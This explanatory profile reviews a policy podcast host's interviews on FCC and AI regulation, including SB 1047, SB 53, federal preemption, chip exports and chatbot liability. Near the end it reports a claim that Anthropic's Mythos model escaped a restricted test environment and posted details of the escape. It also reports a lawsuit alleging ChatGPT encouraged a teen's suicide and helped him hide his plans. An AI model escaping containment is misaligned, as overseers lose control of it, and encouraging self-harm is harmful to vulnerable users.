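The Center Edge began in May 2026. Its name comes from the idea that policy gets made in the political centre while exaggerated rhetoric comes from the edges. The launch notice cites examples such as the prediction that repealing net neutrality would kill the internet, and warnings that China will win unless Washington does what the speaker wants. The Slater letter had included a mild version of the China warning.

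Carr was the first guest on The Center Edge, on 18 May. Swarztrauber told listeners at the start that he had worked for Carr at the FCC, and later mentioned that they had travelled together to meet tower crews. He opened the interview by describing a change in Carr's party. Republicans at the FCC had long wanted fewer rules and more reliance on markets, but Carr was also using the agency's power to bring manufacturing home and protect workers. Swarztrauber said supporters saw this as correcting "free market absolutism" and critics saw it as coercion. He called it "a real shift" but didn't take a side.

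Much of the interview was about equipment. The FCC had stopped approving new models of foreign-made drones and home Wi-Fi routers unless they qualified for an exception. Swarztrauber raised the manufacturers' complaints with Carr and asked how the agency could ban foreign routers when the United States makes hardly any. Carr answered that the government was granting exceptions case by case and that the defense and homeland security departments made those decisions.

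Swarztrauber's best question to Carr was whether the government should drop its old plans to subsidise rural towers if satellites could fill the gaps in phone coverage. The FCC had just approved $42 billion in spectrum sales by EchoStar to AT&T and SpaceX, and SpaceX was expected to use its share to connect ordinary phones directly to satellites. The question was a fair challenge, and Swarztrauber asked it even though he had been praised by the tower builders' association, whose members would presumably build those towers. Carr said only that the conversation was worth having.

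They then discussed the worker protections that Carr had secured when the FCC approved Verizon's purchase of Frontier and T-Mobile's purchase of US Cellular. Carr said he didn't think he would have sought them if he hadn't spent time with tower crews. Asked about conservatives who call this overreach, he said that Trump wants the best deal for the country, and that the FCC had also cut about 130,000 words of regulation. This doesn't really answer the conservatives' objection, which is that the FCC shouldn't use merger approvals to bargain for unrelated benefits, even if it gets a good deal.

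The interview was weakest on broadcasting, the part of Carr's record that had drawn the most criticism. Swarztrauber noted that Anna Gomez, the FCC's only Democratic commissioner, was highly critical of Carr's media policy, but he asked how well the two got along rather than whether she was right. His only question about late-night television was which show Carr would watch if trapped on an island, and he didn't follow up when Carr brought up the late-night host Jimmy Kimmel in passing.

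## How did AI enter Swarztrauber's work, and what positions are on record?

AI became a regular part of Swarztrauber's work through The Dynamist, as state legislatures and then Congress began fighting over how to regulate it. He interviewed people who wrote AI policy, lobbied on it or campaigned against it, but he rarely argued publicly about it himself. His few recorded remarks are mostly about how Washington debates AI rather than what the law should be.

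### Hosting The Dynamist

It isn't clear exactly when Swarztrauber became the host of *The Dynamist*, the Foundation for American Innovation's show. Its feed goes back to 2020, but in May 2026 he said only that he had hosted it "over the past few years". He was hosting by 21 May 2024, when episode 64 covered a California AI bill.

AI took up more of The Dynamist over time. Of the fourteen episodes listed on Play Podcasts from late August to December 2024, only one was mainly about AI. The subject came up in others, including an interview with Andrew Ferguson, then a Republican member of the Federal Trade Commission. The notes for that episode included the question of how the agency should handle AI. In the second half of 2025, six of twenty episodes were mainly about AI policy or the chips and data centers used for AI.

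The written descriptions of these episodes are good evidence of which disputes Swarztrauber picked and whom he invited, but not of his opinions, because a host can ask a question without believing what it implies.

### California's SB 1047

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophes such as terrorists using AI to build a biological weapon. In its final form, the bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan and keep the ability to shut the models down. The state could have sued developers who failed to take reasonable care if serious harm followed.

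Both guests on The Dynamist's *California Comes for AI w/ Brian Chau & Dean Ball* (2024) were critics of the bill. Chau ran Alliance for the Future, which was campaigning against it, and Ball was a research fellow at the Mercatus Center. Opponents said that the compliance costs and legal risks would help established companies at the expense of smaller and open-source developers. The episode notes linked to a counterargument by the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz.

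Swarztrauber had made much the same argument about Uber's small competitors in 2016. The argument is weak against a bill with a $100 million threshold, since very few start-ups spend that much on training. It is stronger when applied to open models, which a large company trains and then lets anyone download and modify. If that company could be liable for what strangers did with its model, it might stop releasing models, which would hurt the small developers who build on them even though the law wouldn't apply to those developers.

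The state senate passed the bill 30 to 9 in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large model, and argued that the danger depends on where and how people use it. Wiener replied that companies building extremely powerful technology now faced no binding restrictions. The best argument on Wiener's side is that a general-purpose model has no single use for a regulator to watch. The developer can test the model before release, while a regulator who waits for a dangerous use to appear may be too late to prevent the harm.

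Four days after the veto, Swarztrauber discussed it with Ball and Sam Hammond, the foundation's senior economist, in The Dynamist's *Gov. Newsom Vetoes Controversial AI Bill w/ Dean Ball & Sam Hammond* (2024). The episode notes were mostly about the politics, including who now had influence over AI policy and how the factions lined up. The factions crossed party lines, with Elon Musk supporting the bill and Nancy Pelosi, Google and OpenAI opposing it.

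### Training data and imitation voices

Earlier that summer, Swarztrauber had covered a dispute between AI companies and artists. OpenAI had withdrawn a voice called Sky after Scarlett Johansson complained that it sounded like her, although the company said the voice belonged to a different actress. Joshua Levine and Luke Hogg, both from the foundation, joined him on The Dynamist to discuss the case and whether companies should have to pay artists for the work they use to train their models.

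Imitating a performer's voice and training a model on existing works raise separate legal problems. Copyright covers a recording but not the sound of someone's voice, so a performer who objects to an imitation has to rely mostly on state laws against exploiting a person's identity. Training involves copying works, and the companies' main defence is fair use, which permits some copying without permission. Courts consider both whether the copy serves a new purpose and whether it hurts the market for the original. Developers stress the new purpose, because a model learns patterns and isn't meant to republish the works. Artists stress the harm to their market, since a model trained on illustrations can produce cheap ones for the same customers.

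Hogg had written about the NO AI FRAUD Act, a bill in Congress that would have given people a property right in their voice and likeness. Levine had written about another bill, the COPIED Act, which dealt with labelling the origin of digital content and with training on labelled work without consent. The episode notes also mentioned the possible drawbacks of regulation while the United States was trying to beat China in AI. An artist could fairly answer that this competition is a reason for the country to pay artists for training data rather than expect it for free.

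### Chips and China

China came up again in August 2025, when Levine returned with Charles Clancy, chief technology officer of MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government. They discussed the White House's new AI Action Plan. Clancy's team had found that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, beat American ones on key benchmarks. He wanted federal AI labs, ambitious research challenges and market incentives that would draw private companies into public projects, without copying China's system.

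On 16 September, Swarztrauber discussed Nvidia and Intel. Nvidia designs the chips behind much of the AI boom but depends mainly on a Taiwanese company to make them. Intel makes its own advanced chips but had missed the smartphone and AI booms. The Trump administration had just made unusual deals with both companies. It let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip to China in exchange for 15 percent of the sales, and it took a 10 percent stake in Intel for about $10 billion in outstanding federal grants.

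The guest was Oren Cass, founder of American Compass, a conservative think tank that wants the government to help rebuild industry. Cass supported the federal subsidies for chip factories and criticised the decision to let Nvidia sell more to China. Every shipment eases the shortage of computing power that is one of the main things holding Chinese developers back, though supporters of the sales say that Chinese companies with access to Nvidia chips have less reason to develop their own. The 15 percent payment to the Treasury doesn't reduce any threat the chips pose to national security.

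Swarztrauber doesn't appear to have taken a side on H20 chip exports to China. The Foundation for American Innovation lists a filing of 18 March 2025 on Chinese semiconductors under his name, but it was for a US Trade Representative investigation into imports from China. The investigation was opened under Section 301, a law that allows tariffs in response to unfair foreign trade practices. It mainly concerned older types of chips, which go into cars and appliances, and whether Chinese state support was driving competitors out of business. The foundation's profile gives only the filing's title, which doesn't show what he wanted done about imports or exports.

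### SB 53 and the case for regulating use

A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed a narrower California law, SB 53. It requires developers of the most powerful models to publish how they assess and reduce risks, report critical safety incidents to the state, and protect whistleblowers. Wiener's SB 1047 had relied much more on legal liability.

On 21 October 2025, Swarztrauber discussed the law with Matt Perault and Jai Ramaswamy of Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups. They argued that governments should punish the misuse of AI and leave its development alone. In a16z's *who regulates ai*, they propose a similar division, with states policing harms such as fraud within their borders and Congress handling the national market. They think a state that regulates how companies build models may exceed its constitutional authority and end up setting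 the rules for the whole country.

Perault and Ramaswamy also objected to exempting small companies on the basis of training cost or computing power. They have a point, since a fixed threshold will catch smaller developers as computing gets cheaper, and a small model trained on dangerous biological data could be a bigger threat than a huge chatbot. But SB 53 imposes its heaviest duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so those duties are unlikely to affect start-ups for now.

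Perault and Ramaswamy's focus on misuse works well for fraud, where a court can punish the offender and compensate the victim. It's much less convincing for catastrophic risks. A court may be unable to punish someone who uses AI to start an epidemic, and it couldn't undo the damage. A disclosure law is a fairly low-burden way to learn about such dangers earlier. Perault and Ramaswamy also work for a firm whose investments would benefit from lighter rules. That doesn't make them wrong, but it is a reason to want a supporter of the law in the same conversation.

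### Data centers

Swarztrauber's next AI episode, on 17 November, was about data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. The episode notes gave an estimate of more than $1 trillion in capital spending on data centers over four years. Communities in places such as Northern Virginia and Umatilla, Oregon, were deciding whether the jobs and tax revenue were worth the noise and the demand for water and power. The guests were Asad Ramzanali, a former White House science official under President Biden, and Daniel King, who studied AI and energy at the foundation.

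The hardest question is who pays for the electricity grid. If a utility builds new lines and power plants for a data center and spreads the cost over all its customers, households pay more, and may keep paying even if the data center closes early. But if the data center's owner agrees to cover those costs, a large customer with steady demand can also help pay for the existing grid, which lowers everyone else's share. The notes allowed for both outcomes. Residents therefore have good reason to care about who pays under the contract, as well as about the building itself.

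### The fight over federal preemption

Federal preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, was the podcast's most persistent AI dispute in 2025. That summer, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, sought a ten-year moratorium on most state and local regulation of AI. He tied it to rural broadband funding so that Republicans could include it in a budget bill and pass it with a simple majority in the Senate.

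The moratorium split the right, with opponents including Steve Bannon, Senators Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn, and Republican governors, as well as Democrats and child safety advocates, according to the notes to a July episode of the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Dynamist*. Blackburn negotiated a five-year version that exempted laws on child safety and people's rights to their own likeness, then withdrew her support. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1, but that margin overstates the opposition, because Cruz also voted to remove it after the deal collapsed. Swarztrauber's guests on the episode were Hogg and James Wallner, the foundation's vice president for policy. The episode's notes also include doubts about whether the alliance between technology executives and the Trump administration could last.

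By November, President Trump was calling for a single federal standard, and House Majority Leader Steve Scalise wanted to put preemption into the annual defense bill. Swarztrauber invited Ball back on 24 November. Ball had since been the main staff author of the AI Action Plan at the White House and was now a senior fellow at the foundation. Supporters of preemption were promising some federal rules on AI safety and child protection this time, but some Republicans still objected, including Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis. The question in the notes was whether Congress could agree on a standard that did more than restrict the states.

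Supporters of preemption argue that companies release the same model nationwide, that fifty sets of rules cost more to follow than one, and that the strictest large state may in practice set the rules for people who can't vote there. Critics answer that Congress has passed very little on AI, so blocking state laws could leave people with no protection. Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) adds that the companies would still have influence in Washington, while state representatives could no longer act for their residents. These objections are very strong against Cruz's moratorium, which came with no federal standards, but weaker against a bill that replaces state rules with serious national ones.

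The defense bill passed without preemption. Trump issued an executive order in December, but a president can't cancel state laws by order, so the administration turned to the courts. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) reports that Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's AI law in April 2026 and that the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and the court blocked enforcement three days later. Because the state had already agreed to the pause, the case is a poor guide to how a judge would rule in a contested one.

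Congress tried again in June, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would stop states from regulating AI development for three years (Mackie, 2026, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*). Jung, a lawyer at TechFreedom, argued that preemption would need a bipartisan compromise even with all three branches of the federal government involved.

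### Chatbots, children and free speech

Swarztrauber discussed AI again on 27 May 2026 in the second full episode of *The Center Edge*. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, had sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged him and helped him hide his plans from his parents. AI companies facing such lawsuits have argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers what their chatbots produce.

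Both guests, former Hawley chief counsel John Ehrett and Brad Littlejohn of American Compass, thought free speech law had gone wrong. They had written an essay arguing that AI may require a serious change of course. On The National Affairs Podcast, Ehrett discussed the view that courts have interpreted free speech so broadly that nobody can hold technology companies responsible for obvious misconduct.

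The best reply is that the First Amendment protects listeners as well as speakers. If a chatbot's answers had no protection, a state could punish a company because its chatbot criticised the governor. But a court can protect political answers without throwing out every lawsuit over a child's death. Many of these lawsuits concern the product's design, such as whether the company left out a safeguard it knew how to build. A judge can consider that without ruling on anyone's opinions.

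This episode would have benefited from a guest who disagreed. Swarztrauber had already moderated a debate in December 2024 between a lawyer who supported a Texas law requiring pornography sites to check users' ages and one who opposed it.

Joel Thayer, president of the institute that sponsors The Center Edge, made a broader conservative case for regulation that month in the Washington Examiner's *Trusting the market on AI isn’t conservative. It’s dangerous* (2026). He wrote it as a fellow of the America First Policy Institute, and it doesn't state Swarztrauber's views. Thayer argues that companies seeking profit won't reliably protect children, privacy or competition, and that a few firms could use their control of AI to shape public opinion. He wants targeted rules on transparency, accountability and fair access, and warns that waiting too long to act on social media let a few companies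 entrench their power.

Some of Thayer's evidence is alarming, including Anthropic's report that its Mythos model escaped a restricted test environment and posted details of the escape online. But Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25 percent chance of things going very badly, which covers much more than extinction, and Thayer writes that he sees a 25 percent chance of AI destroying humanity. Libertarians would say that rules on "fair access" could become the heavy regulation Thayer promises to avoid, and the essay has too little detail to reassure them.

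### Swarztrauber's own remarks

Swarztrauber's signed work mentions AI mainly to support other causes, as in the Slater letter and his article on federal computer systems. He doesn't appear to have taken a public position on SB 1047, SB 53 or federal preemption.

He came closest to a general view in the introduction to *The Center Edge*, where he said policy fights "only get resolved when enough people in the middle of the room can agree" and named AI as an example. This is a reasonable account of Congress, where Cruz failed and Obernolte sought a Democrat's support. It fits the states less well, since Democrats control California's government and could pass SB 53 without Republican help.

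Swarztrauber also said that extreme arguments in technology policy are "almost always exaggerated", and that his favourite example was the warning about China winning. His own podcast had used the race with China as an argument quite often, including in the notes on copyright and the AI Action Plan. He allowed that "sometimes the edge case is the whole point", which matters for AI because people who worry about catastrophic risk are asking governments to prepare for something that may be unlikely but would be terrible. A politician looking for a moderate position can easily dismiss their warnings as exaggeration.

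Another of his examples was the warning that age verification is the first step to an authoritarian digital ID. He had co-written a paper on how to make age verification work, so here he was judging criticism of his own work.
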